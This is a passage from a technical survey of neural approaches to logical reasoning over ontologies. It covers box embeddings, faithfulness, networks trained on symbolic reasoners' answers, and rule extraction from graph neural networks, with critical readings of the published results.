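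Trained losses are also seldom zero, and a positive margin weakens the theorem even when the losses are zero. With γ = 0.1, each box in a chain of ten inclusions can stick out of the next by 0.1 while every axiom still has zero loss. The first box can then stick out of the last by 1, which gives the conclusion a loss of 0.9.

Another problem is that negative examples can train the network to reject statements the ontology entails. Designers add negatives because otherwise the boxes could satisfy every axiom by growing until they coincide. The usual negatives are randomly altered axioms that do not appear in the ontology. Cat ⊑ HeartedAnimal is entailed but does not appear there either, so the program can pick it as a negative.

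### Weak and strong faithfulness

Researchers use three properties to compare a geometry with a knowledge base. *BoxLitE* (Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) defines the first two below, and *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* (Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães, 2023) defines the third.

- A geometry is *KB entailed* if every statement that the knowledge base entails holds in it.
- It is *weakly faithful* if every statement that holds in it is consistent with the knowledge base.
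- It is *strongly faithful* if every statement that holds in it follows from the knowledge base.

The first property corresponds to completeness, and strong faithfulness corresponds to soundness. VaccinatedAnimal ⊑ Mammal is compatible with weak faithfulness but not with strong faithfulness. Plain EL has no negation and cannot express a contradiction, so weak faithfulness is useless as a test there. Even a geometry that gives every class the same box passes.

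Lacerda and colleagues consider strong faithfulness highly desirable for general axioms but not for facts about individuals. An embedding that is strongly faithful to the facts cannot suggest plausible missing facts, which is what most users want from it.

### When a strongly faithful geometry exists

Lacerda and colleagues study ELH, which is EL plus inclusions between relations, such as "having a father is a way of having a parent". Their proofs translate a *canonical model* into geometry. A canonical model is a single model in which exactly the entailed statements are true. It contains a generic cat that is a mammal and a hearted animal but nothing else, and a generic pet mammal that is not vaccinated. Every statement that does not follow is therefore false of some object in the model.

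If regions may have any shape, one dimension is enough for all of ELH, and the result also holds in higher dimensions. The construction numbers the objects 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gives object d the interval from d up to d + 1, together with its mirror image below zero. Each class is the union of its members' intervals. The proof as printed has a gap because its canonical model starts from named individuals only. Given just the facts A(a) and B(a), that model makes A ⊑ B true, although this does not follow from the facts. The gap closes if the model also starts with a generic member for every class expression.

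When a class is scattered across the space in fragments, closeness in the space means nothing. Designers usually want convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Balls and boxes are both convex.

One dimension is not enough when regions are convex. Suppose the ontology contains only three facts, that Tom is an A, a B and a C. The regions are then three intervals that share Tom's point. The interval that starts furthest to the right and the one that ends furthest to the left overlap inside the third, so a statement such as A ⊓ C ⊑ B holds although it does not follow from the ontology. (If one interval has both ends, it lies inside the other two, and a statement such as A ⊑ B holds, which does not follow either.) Lacerda and colleagues' proof ends with one class inside the union of the other two, which ELH cannot express because it has no "or". ELH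 can express the violation given by the overlap.

The Cat placement has the same defect. Widening VaccinatedAnimal to [1.2, 7] removes the claims that vaccinated animals are mammals and that they are pets, but the placement still implies that every pet mammal is vaccinated. A second coordinate fixes this if only Cat and VaccinatedAnimal are narrow in it.

With enough dimensions, convex regions can represent normalised ELH ontologies. The construction uses one coordinate for each individual, one for each class, and one for each pair of a relation and an object in the canonical model. Each object becomes a list of zeros and ones, so the generic cat has 1 for Cat, Mammal and HeartedAnimal and 0 for Pet. Each class is the convex hull of its members, the smallest convex region that contains them. Every point in the hull for Pet has 1 in the Pet coordinate, so the generic cat is outside it and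 Cat ⊑ Pet remains false.

| Fragment | Regions | Dimensions | Does a strongly faithful geometry always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELH | Any shape | Any number, from one upwards | Yes |
| ELH, normalised or not | Convex | One | No |
| Normalised ELH | Convex | Individuals + classes + relations × objects | Yes |

The canonical model for the last row has an object for every pair of classes. For an ontology with 10,000 classes and ten relations, the construction would therefore use about 500 million coordinates, whereas trained embeddings usually have a few hundred. The theorem does not show that so many are necessary. It applies to convex hulls, so it does not establish strong faithfulness for balls or boxes.

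### Axioms as hard constraints

Lourenço and colleagues avoid imperfectly trained axioms by choosing a different logic, DL-Lite^H. It can express that something has a part, but it cannot directly express that the part is a heart, and it does not allow "and" on the left of an axiom. Every general axiom then becomes a set of linear inequalities between the edges of boxes. A solver must satisfy these inequalities exactly while fitting the facts as well as it can.

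Every consistent DL-Lite^H knowledge base provably has a box embedding that satisfies it and is strongly faithful. The solver may not find that embedding. Any solution it returns satisfies all the general axioms but may contain accidental truths.

The restriction on "and" is necessary because the method relies on convex optimisation, where the average of two permitted solutions must also be permitted. Suppose E ends at 0, and the overlap of C and D must end no further right than E. The overlap ends where whichever of C and D ends first, so C and D can end at 1 and 0, or at 0 and 1. Averaging these solutions makes C and D both end at 0.5, so their overlap extends beyond E.

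The experiments used four sets of family facts and tested only facts that follow from the axioms but were not stated. BoxLitE ranked the correct answer first in 55% of cases on the smallest set and 25% on the largest. BoxE, an earlier box method that received the facts but none of the axioms, did so in 72% and 44%. BoxLitE had a higher mean reciprocal rank than BoxE on only one of the four sets. Satisfying the general axioms exactly is therefore not enough for good deduction about individuals. BoxLitE still satisfies the facts only approximately, and statements that are true by accident can outrank entailed ones. The researchers also mention their simple search for training settings as a possible cause.

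### Overlaps, relations, negation and "or"

The overlap of two balls is a lens, so methods that represent concepts as balls cannot represent "pet and mammal" exactly. Boxes solve this because the overlap of two boxes is also a box. But two boxes overlap only if they overlap in every coordinate. If the probability of overlap is 0.9 in each of 50 coordinates, independently, the probability that the boxes share a point is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. TransBox therefore lets an overlap be empty in some coordinates without making the whole class empty.

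A fixed shift cannot represent most relations. If Bob has two parents and "has parent" is the shift v, both parents lie at Bob + v, so they are the same point. TransBox represents a relation as a box of differences, which allows many parents and many children. It also handles chains of relations, because adding the box for "parent" to itself gives a box for "grandparent".

Box²EL, a system by Jackermeier and colleagues, gives each relation a head box and a tail box, and each class a bump, a vector that shifts the classes related to it. Mammal ⊑ ∃hasPart.Heart holds if Mammal, shifted by Heart's bump, lies in hasPart's head box, and Heart, shifted by Mammal's bump, lies in its tail box. Without bumps, everything in the head box would be related to everything in the tail box. Yang and colleagues point out that this would make every relation transitive, so if Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is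 a parent of Cleo, Ann would also be a parent of Cleo.

They call a method EL++-closed if overlaps, "has some" classes and chains of relations always produce the kinds of region the method uses. Methods that use balls fail because the overlap of two balls is not generally a ball, and Box²EL fails because it defines no bump for a class such as "pet and mammal". Two other box methods, ELBE and BoxEL, are EL++-closed but cannot represent many-to-many relations. According to Lacerda and colleagues, ELEm, ELBE and Box²EL also treat "nothing has a wheel as a part" as "nothing has any part". Combined with the axiom about hearts, this would imply that there are no mammals.

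Negation and "or" are harder, because neither the outside of a box nor the union of two boxes is generally a box. For negation, BoxLitE substitutes a second box, called the complement box. If the space runs from −4 to 4 and a class is [−3.5, −1.5], its complement box is [−0.5, 5.5], ignoring a small safety gap. A point at −1 lies in neither box, so its membership is unknown. This substitute is enough for axioms such as "no father is a mother", but DL-Lite^H has no "or".

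For ALC, which has both negation and disjunction, Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter proposed cones aligned with the axes. In two dimensions, if class A is the positive half of the horizontal axis, then "not A" is the whole left half-plane. "A or not A" is the smallest such cone that contains both, which is the entire plane. The point (1, 1) is therefore in "A or not A" but in neither A nor "not A". Similarly, an ontology may not settle whether Tom is a cat, even though "cat or not a cat" is certain. Jackermeier and colleagues note that the work was mainly theoretical, with no implementation or experiments. FALCON, another method for ALC, uses fuzzy sets, so its results also depend on the choice of fuzzy connectives.

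### Recovering entailed axioms

Most evaluations remove some axioms from an ontology and test whether the embedding ranks them highly. The removed axioms need not follow from the rest, so this measures plausible guessing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Ontology Encoders*, also tested deduction by training on a whole ontology and testing on subclass statements that follow from it but are not among its axioms.

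OnT puts each class expression into words, such as "something that is parent of some person", and uses a language model to map the text to a point in hyperbolic space, a curved space with plenty of room for branching hierarchies. Training places related classes close together and more general classes nearer the centre. OnT represents each relation as a rotation with a change of scale. If the scale stays the same, "A is a subclass of B" and "having some A is a subclass of having some B" get equal scores when OnT computes the second from the rotated points. This matches a valid inference in EL, where the second statement follows from the first.

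The table gives the results for GALEN, a medical ontology. Each cell shows how often the correct answer ranked in the top 1, 10 and 100.

| Method | Removed axioms | Entailed subclass statements |
|---|---|---|
| ELEm (balls) | 14% / 50% / 68% | 0% / 3% / 9% |
| Box²EL | 12% / 38% / 58% | 0% / 3% / 15% |
| TransBox | 11% / 41% / 62% | 0% / 2% / 6% |
| OnT | 25% / 50% / 69% | 0% / 5% / 28% |

On the other two ontologies, OnT placed about 40% of the entailed statements in the top 100, and again none came first. (GALEN is the safest comparison, because the paper prints identical deduction results for Box²EL on the other two, probably a copying error.)

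The scores of zero are partly due to the measure. GALEN entails 335,002 unstated subclass relations, so many classes have several correct superclasses, and only one can rank first. But this doesn't fully explain OnT's average rank of 913 for an entailed superclass, since few classes have hundreds of superclasses. Baader and colleagues' algorithm derives all the entailed relations.

OnT probably has trouble with long chains because it scores distances between points instead of testing containment. Even if each class is close to its direct superclass, a superclass ten levels up can be far away while an unrelated sibling is nearby. Box methods should not have this problem, but their theorem requires zero loss. Yang and colleagues trained the box methods with 200 dimensions and tried margins of up to 0.15.

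Reading names is useful for building ontologies. OnT gave a high score to a link between "stomach structure" and "digestive organ structure" that the editors of a new anatomy ontology had missed. It can also encode classes that were absent from training, but this isn't transfer to new names in the logical sense. The same is true of the text-based vectors that Ebrahimi and colleagues gave to Logic Tensor Networks.

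A test from September 2026 also includes statements that the ontology rules out. In *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) check whether methods score entailed statements above undetermined ones, and undetermined ones above contradictory ones. None of the seven methods they tested did so throughout. The table shows results for simple subclass statements in a small pizza ontology. It includes TransE, which treats relations as shifts between points.

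| Method | Entailed scores above contradictory | Contradictory scores at least as high as undetermined | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEm | 70% | 48% | 0.14 |
| Box²EL | 74% | 60% | 0.17 |
| TransE | 61% | 61% | 0.20 |

Random guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. TransE had the best rank of the seven methods, but it tended to score impossible statements above merely unproven ones, which the rank does not show.

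For axioms of the form A ⊓ B ⊑ C, ELEm and a related ball method ranked entailed statements above contradictory ones only 2–5% of the time, far below chance. Mashkova and Hoehndorf attribute this to the released code, whose loss ignores the size of C, so a contradictory axiom can score well just because C lies near the centre. Box²EL reached 39%, still below chance. All the methods did much better on statements that two classes share no members.

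The researchers also replaced the random negative examples with statements that contradict the ontology. This reduced the share of wrongly ordered statements in all 12 combinations of method and axiom type, by up to 13 percentage points, but the mean reciprocal rank fell in six. The share of wrongly ordered statements stayed above 43% in most combinations.

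## Training a network on a symbolic reasoner's answers

Logic Tensor Networks and box embeddings learn from the axioms of a knowledge base. Another approach is to train a network on examples of correct deduction:

1. Collect or generate many knowledge bases.
2. Run a symbolic reasoner on each one to compute what follows from it.
3. Train the network to reproduce the reasoner's answers, then test it on new cases.

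In the family example, a classifier would learn to answer "yes" to ancestor(Ann, Cleo), and a generator would learn to output all three ancestor facts. The reasoner can correctly label as many examples as the designer wants, which is rare in machine learning.

### Memory networks and new names

In RDFS, a simple web standard, every statement is a triple, such as (Cat, subClassOf, Mammal), and thirteen fixed Datalog rules produce the consequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a memory network to decide whether a triple follows from up to about 1,000 others. Before training, a program replaces every name outside the RDFS vocabulary with a random number from a fixed list, so Cat might be number 17 in one knowledge base and number 402 in the next. The network therefore cannot rely on what a name meant in training. It stores a vector for each known triple, compares the triple being tested with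 all of them, and updates its representation of the tested triple with a weighted sum that favors the best matches. After one or more rounds, it decides whether the triple follows.

The table shows results after training on a collection of web ontologies.

| Test | Entailed triples accepted | Other triples rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked Data (public fact collections) | 98% | 93% | 96% |
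| Held-out part of the training collection | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Ontologies from a different field | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Synthetic, with long chains of inference | 49% | 54% | 52% |
| Linked Data, with more plausible wrong triples | 98% | 16% | 86% |
| The same, after training on such triples | 72% | 56% | 91% |

The random numbering helps with new names. Without it, the network rejected only 46% of the wrong triples in the first test. But the wrong triples in that test were made by swapping one element at random, and the network accepted most wrong triples that more closely resembled true ones.

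The accuracies in the last two rows look far too high. Half of the triples in these tests were entailed, so a network that accepts 98% of those and rejects 16% of the others has an accuracy of 57%, not 86%. The difference arises because Ebrahimi and colleagues filled up each batch to 100 questions with empty entries and counted these in the accuracy, though not in the other columns. If the network labelled all this padding correctly, the padding must have made up between two thirds and three quarters of the entries. Padding can also lower the accuracy. One variant of the network was right on about 95% of the real triples but had an accuracy of only 28%, because it labelled the padding "not entailed".

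Accuracy also fell with derivation depth. On the ontologies from a different field, the F1 score was 0.78 for conclusions from the first round of rule application, 0.44 for the second and 0.06 for the third. Only 1% of the training examples needed three rounds, and Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect this shortage is the cause. Changing the number of attention rounds from one to ten made almost no difference, so a round of attention does not correspond to a round of inference.

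### One ontology per network

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2018), in *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks*, made the task easier by training a separate network for each ontology, so that the rules stay fixed and only the facts change. Their recursive reasoning network handles OWL 2 RL, a subset of the web ontology language that works much like Datalog.

The network gives each individual a random vector and reads the facts one at a time. When it reads parent(Ann, Bob), a layer reserved for "parent" updates the vectors of Ann and Bob. When it reads parent(Bob, Cleo), information about Ann can pass from Bob's vector to Cleo's. The network goes through all the facts several times so that information can travel further. Afterwards, a small network for "ancestor" predicts whether one person is an ancestor of another from their two vectors alone.

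Each network learned from 5,000 small knowledge bases. The table gives the results for relations that the network had to infer, next to the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Data | Accuracy | Always the more common answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees | 99.9% | 98.6% | 0.976 |
| Countries, hardest version | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.916 |
| DBpedia (facts from Wikipedia) | 98.9% | 85.5% | 0.962 |
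| Claros (archaeological objects) | 99.6% | 69.4% | 0.997 |

These are strong results, especially on the two real data sets, but the F1 scores describe them better than the accuracies do. The family task also departs from classical entailment. One family of 12 people has 4,032 inferences, one for every possible statement (28 relations × 12 × 12 pairs), so the training data rest on the closed-world assumption.

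This network's answers depend on the names of classes and relations, since each has its own layer, but not on the names of individuals, whose vectors start out random. If an engineer deletes a rule from the ontology, the network will keep applying it until someone trains a new network.

### Near misses in EL+

EL+ extends EL with inclusions between relations and chains of relations. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that process a sequence step by step, to generate everything that follows from an EL+ ontology. They encoded each axiom as four numbers. With ten class names, for example, C2 ⊑ C10 becomes (0, 0.2, 1, 0).

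The best network had an F1 score of 0.155 on synthetic ontologies, compared with 0.014 for random guesses. On samples from the medical ontology SNOMED, the scores were 0.017 and 0.004. Giving one version of the network the axioms behind each inference step did not help.

The encoding may be partly to blame. In one case the reasoner derived C2 ⊑ C10 and the network's closest answer was C1 ⊑ C9. The numbers are almost the same, so the training loss is small, but the program had assigned them at random, and C9 is no more related to C10 than C3 is. Such near misses are logically wrong, although Ebrahimi and colleagues saw them as a sign that the network was learning the shape of the inferences. In a SNOMED example, the correct conclusion was that a certain layer of tissue is part of some subcutaneous tissue, but the network placed it in the little finger.

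### Pointer networks and the padding problem

A pointer network looks better suited to the task because it produces positions in its input instead of names. If the input is "Cat subClassOf Feline Feline subClassOf Mammal", the conclusion that cats are mammals is the sequence 1, 2, 6, and renaming all the classes doesn't change it.

*On the Capabilities of Pointer Networks for Deep Deductive Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Eberhart and Hitzler, 2021) reported "exact match accuracy" of up to 99% for RDFS and 49–73% for EL+. When the network was trained on RDFS data from one field and tested on another, it reached 47–96%. These results would have made it the first accurate system that both generated conclusions and transferred to new names.

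The RDFS results did not hold up. In 2024, Hitzler, Rayan and colleagues reported in *Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem* that a pointer network trained on a data set of about 16,000 RDFS graphs got fewer than 10% of whole triples right. The earlier scores had counted single tokens, and padding had strongly affected them. The paper gave no new figures for EL+.

Accuracy per position can be much higher than accuracy per triple. Suppose the correct output is six triples, or 18 names, and the program pads it to 180 positions. A network that gets all the padding and half of the names right scores 171 out of 180, or 95%. If its errors are independent, only one triple in eight is completely correct on average. Precision and recall over whole triples, excluding the padding and the stated facts, are therefore more informative than accuracy per position.

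### Generating conclusions and transferring to new names

In their 2024 comparison of twelve systems, Hitzler and colleagues rated only the RDFS memory network as fully transferable. That network answers yes or no instead of generating conclusions, so none of the twelve both generates conclusions and transfers fully. Combining the two is hard because a generator has to output names, and a network with a fixed list of output names cannot produce new ones. Pointer networks remove this obstacle, but they still have to learn which names belong together.

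Adamski and Potoniec's system for ALC keeps its reasoning component fixed but trains new vectors for each new knowledge base, reaching an accuracy of about 97%. Training these vectors requires a symbolic reasoner's answers for the new knowledge base, so the network cannot replace the reasoner there.

Another limitation is that the memory network can handle only about a thousand triples. Hitzler and colleagues estimate that an accurate, transferable generator for RDFS would already be useful if it could handle about a million.

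### What complexity theory rules out

*Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem* also contains an argument about the cost of learning to reason. Take ALC with general axioms, for which inference is EXPTIME-complete, and suppose that a designer has a cheap way to generate training data, a cheap way to train, and a guarantee that the trained network is always right. Anyone could then answer an ALC question as follows:

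1. Generate training data for questions of that size.
2. Train a network on the data.
3. Give the network the question.

If all three steps took polynomial time, together they would be a polynomial-time algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem, and mathematicians have proved that no such algorithm exists. So generating the data or training the network must take more than polynomial time, or the network must make mistakes.

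The argument concerns how the computation required grows as questions get larger, so it does not rule out a network that is perfect on every ontology with up to 1,000 axioms. It also does not explain the failures described above, because inference in RDFS and EL+ takes only polynomial time.

A laboratory could also devote huge one-off resources to data and training to get a network that answers quickly. Hitzler and colleagues study the separate question of whether a small enough network exists by treating networks as circuits.

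| Problem | Can a network of polynomial size always be right? |
|---|---|
| SROIQ | No, however it is trained |
| ALC with general axioms | Unknown; nobody had ruled out even three layers of threshold units |
| Satisfiability of propositional formulas | Probably not, but this is unproved |

Suppose a freshly trained network can make errors but, for every SROIQ question, is right with a probability clearly above one half. Training many networks and taking a majority vote would then give a reliable answer. Hitzler and colleagues conclude that, even with these errors, if training takes little computation, no program that uses only a polynomial amount of memory can generate the training data.

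But this version still requires the network to do better than chance on every question. The argument therefore does not apply to a network that is right on 95% of a test set and always wrong on the same difficult 5%. Most published accuracies are averages over a test set, like that 95%.

A network's average score depends on how the designer generated the test questions. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) argues that any efficient procedure for generating labelled examples of an NP-hard problem samples from a strictly easier problem. A network can do well on those examples without being able to solve the original problem. Experiments on comparing database queries confirmed that biased data made networks look better than they were. Test sets for neural reasoners should therefore go beyond questions from the generator used for training, and include ontologies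 that people wrote for other purposes and questions that take a symbolic reasoner a long time.

### Retrieving the members of a class

Two newer systems address the narrower task of instance retrieval, or listing every individual in a class such as "pets that have only vaccinated parents". Speed matters because programs that learn class definitions from examples need thousands of these lists.

*Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called EBR. SHOIQ extends ALC with counting, inverse and transitive relations, and classes that consist of one named individual. Unlike the other systems in this section, EBR learns from the knowledge base's own triples instead of a reasoner's answers. It trains vectors with ComplEx and accepts every triple that scores above a threshold. It then uses ordinary set operations to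 find the members of compound classes. For "cat and pet", EBR intersects the two lists of members, and for "not a cat", it takes every individual not on the list of cats.

That treatment of "not" is another form of the closed-world assumption. EBR also leaves out axioms that do not fit into a triple, such as "every mammal has a heart as a part". If Tom is a mammal and the data does not name his heart, EBR has no link from which to conclude that he has a heart.

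On four clean knowledge bases, EBR's lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.99 to 1.00 with those of a symbolic program. This measure divides the number of individuals on both lists by the number on at least one. The vectors had to be large enough, however. On one set of chemical data, most scores were 0 with 32 dimensions and at least 0.97 with 64, probably because the vectors mainly have to store the facts, while the set operations carry out most of the inference. Not counting training, EBR took 10.3 seconds on the chemical data, compared with 10.1 for the symbolic reasoner Pellet and 5.0 for the Fast Instance Checker, a simpler symbolic program.

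Kouagou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *NIR*, returned to training on a reasoner's answers. Each of their networks takes an individual's vector and a class expression in ALCIQ, which is ALC with counting and inverse relations, and estimates the probability that the individual belongs to the class. Three versions read the expression as a string of symbols, using an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) or a transformer. A fourth, called Compositional, has a small network for each of three logical operations and combines them according to the structure of the expression. It still calls Pellet to find the members of each named class.

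The table shows the Jaccard similarity to Pellet's answers and the GRU's running time relative to Pellet's.

| Knowledge base | Compositional | Transformer | GRU | EBR | GRU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 50% longer |
| Carcinogenesis | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | Not finished | 34% shorter |
| Family | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 29% shorter |
| Lymphography | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 100% longer |
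| Mutagenesis | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Not finished | 74% shorter |
| Nctrer | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.003 | 88% shorter |
| Semantic Bible | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 75% shorter |
| Suramin | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 78% shorter |

The LSTM was less accurate than the other three versions on nearly every knowledge base, with scores from 0.69 to 0.89. The networks save time on the larger knowledge bases, but they make errors that the Jaccard score only partly describes. A list that omits one of ten members scores 0.90, and a list with all ten members and one non-member scores 0.91, so the score doesn't show whether a network is unsound or incomplete.

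The answers of networks that read symbols also depend on how the question is written. The transformer gave a probability of 0.29 that a certain eel belongs to the class "not an eel" when the expression had brackets around it, and 0.71 when it didn't. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it therefore classified the eel as not an eel when the brackets were missing.

Kouagou and colleagues left out all class expressions with no members, so the results do not show whether the networks correctly return an empty list. The test expressions were new, but the individuals, classes and relations were the same as in training, so neither EBR nor NIR has been shown to transfer to new names.

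EBR's scores in this table are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues reported perfect lists for Semantic Bible and Family, and average query times of seconds on two knowledge bases where the rerun did not finish in 96 hours. The two teams share several members, so unfamiliarity with the system probably doesn't explain the difference. Kouagou and colleagues suggest that EBR depends heavily on the quality of its vectors. The experiments also used different class expressions and reference programs.

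### Do neural reasoners tolerate noise?

In a signed review of Hitzler and colleagues' paper, Steven Schockaert questioned a common justification for neural reasoners, that they tolerate errors in the data. He argued that one would expect a network that performs deduction almost perfectly to be as intolerant of errors as deduction itself. He also noted that a tiny change to an image can completely change an image classifier's output.

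The definition of entailment supports the first part of his objection. If someone deletes parent(Bob, Cleo) from the family example, a correct reasoner must stop concluding that Ann is an ancestor of Cleo. A network that still draws this conclusion is unsound, unless the deletion was a mistake rather than a correction, in which case the network is tolerating a missing fact. The remaining facts do not show whether the deletion was a mistake.

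Tests with missing facts reward the network for guessing. Kouagou and colleagues deleted 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts about individuals and compared all answers with those Pellet gives for the complete knowledge base. The transformer matched or beat Pellet on several of the reduced knowledge bases, including Semantic Bible and Nctrer. But Pellet loses points because it doesn't draw conclusions that no longer follow from the remaining facts. Kouagou and colleagues also don't specify whether they trained the networks on answers from the complete data, which would have given the networks indirect access to the deleted facts. The Compositional version relies on Pellet for named classes, and its results got worse along with Pellet's.

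Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz removed one fact from each test sample, choosing facts that could not be deduced from the remaining facts and the ontology. Their network filled in 34% of them on DBpedia and 38% on Claros. These answers were therefore not deductions, though they may be useful for completing a database.

Handling contradictions is a better argument for neural reasoners, because a reasoner such as Pellet gives no usable answers once the knowledge base is inconsistent. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz added the negation of one fact to each sample, and the network still predicted that the original fact was true in 88% of cases on DBpedia and 96% on Claros. However, all the original facts were positive, so a program that ignored every negated fact would have scored 100%. The noise was also small, since a DBpedia sample contains about 630 facts on average.

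Kamdem Teyou and colleagues included symbolic programs that keep working when the data are inconsistent, which makes the comparison fairer. They made 10% of the data inconsistent and used each reasoner inside four programs that learn class definitions. On the chemical data, the learned definitions had an F1 score of 1.00 with EBR and 0.93–0.99 with the symbolic Fast Instance Checker. On Vicodi, a collection of historical facts, EBR scored 0.55 with two of the learning programs and 0.36 with the other two, while the Fast Instance Checker scored 0.49 with all four. Symbolic programs can therefore also answer despite a contradiction, and which method does better depends on the data and the learning program.

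## Extracting rules from graph networks and checking them

Testing a network shows only how it handles the knowledge bases in the test set. For some graph neural networks, a program can work out which Datalog rules the network follows on every possible input. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (2022) introduced networks of this kind.

### How a graph network derives a fact

A graph neural network turns facts into a graph. Each individual becomes a node, and each fact about two individuals becomes an edge. A fact about one individual becomes a number at that individual's node, so Student(Cleo) puts a 1 in the "student" position of Cleo's list. Each layer then computes a new list for every node:

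new list = σ(b + A × old list + the sum, over all relations r, of B_r × the combined lists of the node's r-neighbours)

Training adjusts the weights in A and B_r and the biases in b. The function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. After the last layer, the network derives a fact if the corresponding number reaches a threshold.

Here is a two-layer network that looks for people with a student among their grandchildren:

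- Layer 1 computes h, which is 0.8 times the number of a person's children who are students.
- Layer 2 computes g, which is 0.7 times the sum of h over the person's children.
- The network derives StudentGrandparent(x) if g is at least 0.5 for x.

From parent(Ann, Bob), parent(Bob, Cleo) and Student(Cleo), Bob gets h = 0.8 and Ann gets g = 0.56, so the network derives StudentGrandparent(Ann). It appears to follow this rule:

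parent(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z) ∧ Student(z) → StudentGrandparent(x)

With a threshold of 1, Ann would need two student grandchildren, who together give 1.12. The rule would then have to include a second grandchild and the condition that the two are different people.

### What it means for a rule to be sound for a network

A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible set of facts, the network derives everything that the rule derives in one round. A rule can be sound in this sense and still be false. For example, Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks on university data and found that "everything is a publication" was a sound rule for some of them.

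This use of "sound" can be confusing, because it concerns the network's completeness as a reasoner. If every rule in a knowledge base is sound for a network, one pass of the network derives every conclusion that one round of applying the rules would, though it may also derive conclusions that do not follow. Covering further rounds requires further passes, with the network's output added to the facts each time. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, prove that k passes yield at least everything that k rounds of a sound rule yield.

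The rule can be checked without trying every set of facts. None of the student network's weights is negative, so extra facts never lower a value, and names play no part in the calculation. It is therefore enough to give the network the rule's conditions as its only facts and see whether it derives the conclusion. Since two variables can stand for the same person, the rule's three variables give five test sets, ranging from three different people to one person who is their own parent. The network computes 0.56 for x in all five, so the rule is sound.

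### A finite rule set for every monotone network

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that one pass of a monotonic max-sum network is equivalent to one round of a finite Datalog program. These networks have no negative weights, although biases may be negative. They combine neighbours' values by taking the maximum, the sum, or the sum of the k largest. Their activation function must never be negative, must never fall as its input rises, and must grow without limit, which allows ReLU but not the sigmoid.

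A sum can include any number of neighbours, while a rule refers to a fixed number of individuals. A rule can still match the network's output because the network only compares its final value with a threshold. Once enough neighbours raise the value past the threshold, adding more does not change the output. The proof gives a sufficient number of neighbours for each layer, called the layer's capacity. For the last layer of the student network with threshold 1, this is 1 / (0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8, rounded up to 2, and the first layer has a capacity of 3.

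The program's rules are tree-like, meaning their conditions branch out from x and the branches never rejoin. Such a rule can require x to have two different children who are students, but it cannot require two of x's friends to know each other.

In principle, a program can list all tree-like rules up to a certain size and keep those that pass the check, but the amount of computation required quickly becomes large. The student network has only one relation and two classes, yet the theorem's size limit allows about 2.5 million possible sets of conditions if the network takes maximums, and at least 10²⁷ if it takes sums.

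*From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*, by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (April 2026), extended the earlier work with faster algorithms. One takes a single derived fact and quickly finds a sound rule that explains it. Another extracted an equivalent program from each of several trained networks that take maximums. With such a program, a symbolic reasoner can also check the network for false conclusions. If the knowledge base entails every extracted rule, the network will derive only facts that follow from the knowledge base and the facts it receives.

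### High accuracy without sound rules

Negative weights invalidate the check. Suppose the student network also counts each person's student friends in layer 1, and layer 2 subtracts 0.01 for every student friend of x's children. The rule still passes all five tests. But if Bob has seven student friends, Ann's value falls from 0.56 to 0.49, and the network no longer derives that she has a student grandchild. A negative weight closer to zero would cause the same failure if Bob had more student friends.

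Morris and colleagues call an output unbounded if added facts can push it down without limit in this way, and they prove that no rule for such an output is sound. They looked for unbounded outputs in relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), a common baseline for predicting missing facts. For some tests, they applied known rules to facts from WordNet and Freebase and added the conclusions to the data. Hierarchy rules have the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), and symmetry rules the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). The table compares ordinary R-GCNs with versions that have no negative weights.

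| Data and planted rules | R-GCN: accuracy | R-GCN: planted rules that are sound | No negative weights: accuracy | No negative weights: planted rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.9% | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| WordNet, hierarchy with many more examples | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.2% | 0% | 97.5% | 54% |
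| Freebase, symmetry | 94.0% | 0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| Freebase, hierarchy with many more examples | 98.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 52% |

Every output of every ordinary R-GCN was unbounded, even when most of the positive examples came from simple hierarchy rules. Test accuracy therefore did not show whether a network had learned a rule that holds on all inputs.

The proof has a gap for link prediction. To derive facts about two individuals, these networks use an extra node for each pair. The node for (Ann, Bob) has exactly three neighbours, which are Ann, Bob and the reverse pair (Bob, Ann). The proof builds its counterexample by adding a new neighbour to a node, but no set of facts can add one to a pair node. The result therefore covers graphs in general but leaves open whether some rule is sound on all graphs that encode facts about pairs. Counterexamples among such graphs are still plausible, because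 any number of new facts about Ann can change the values at her node, which feed into the pair node.

### Two ways to restrict the weights

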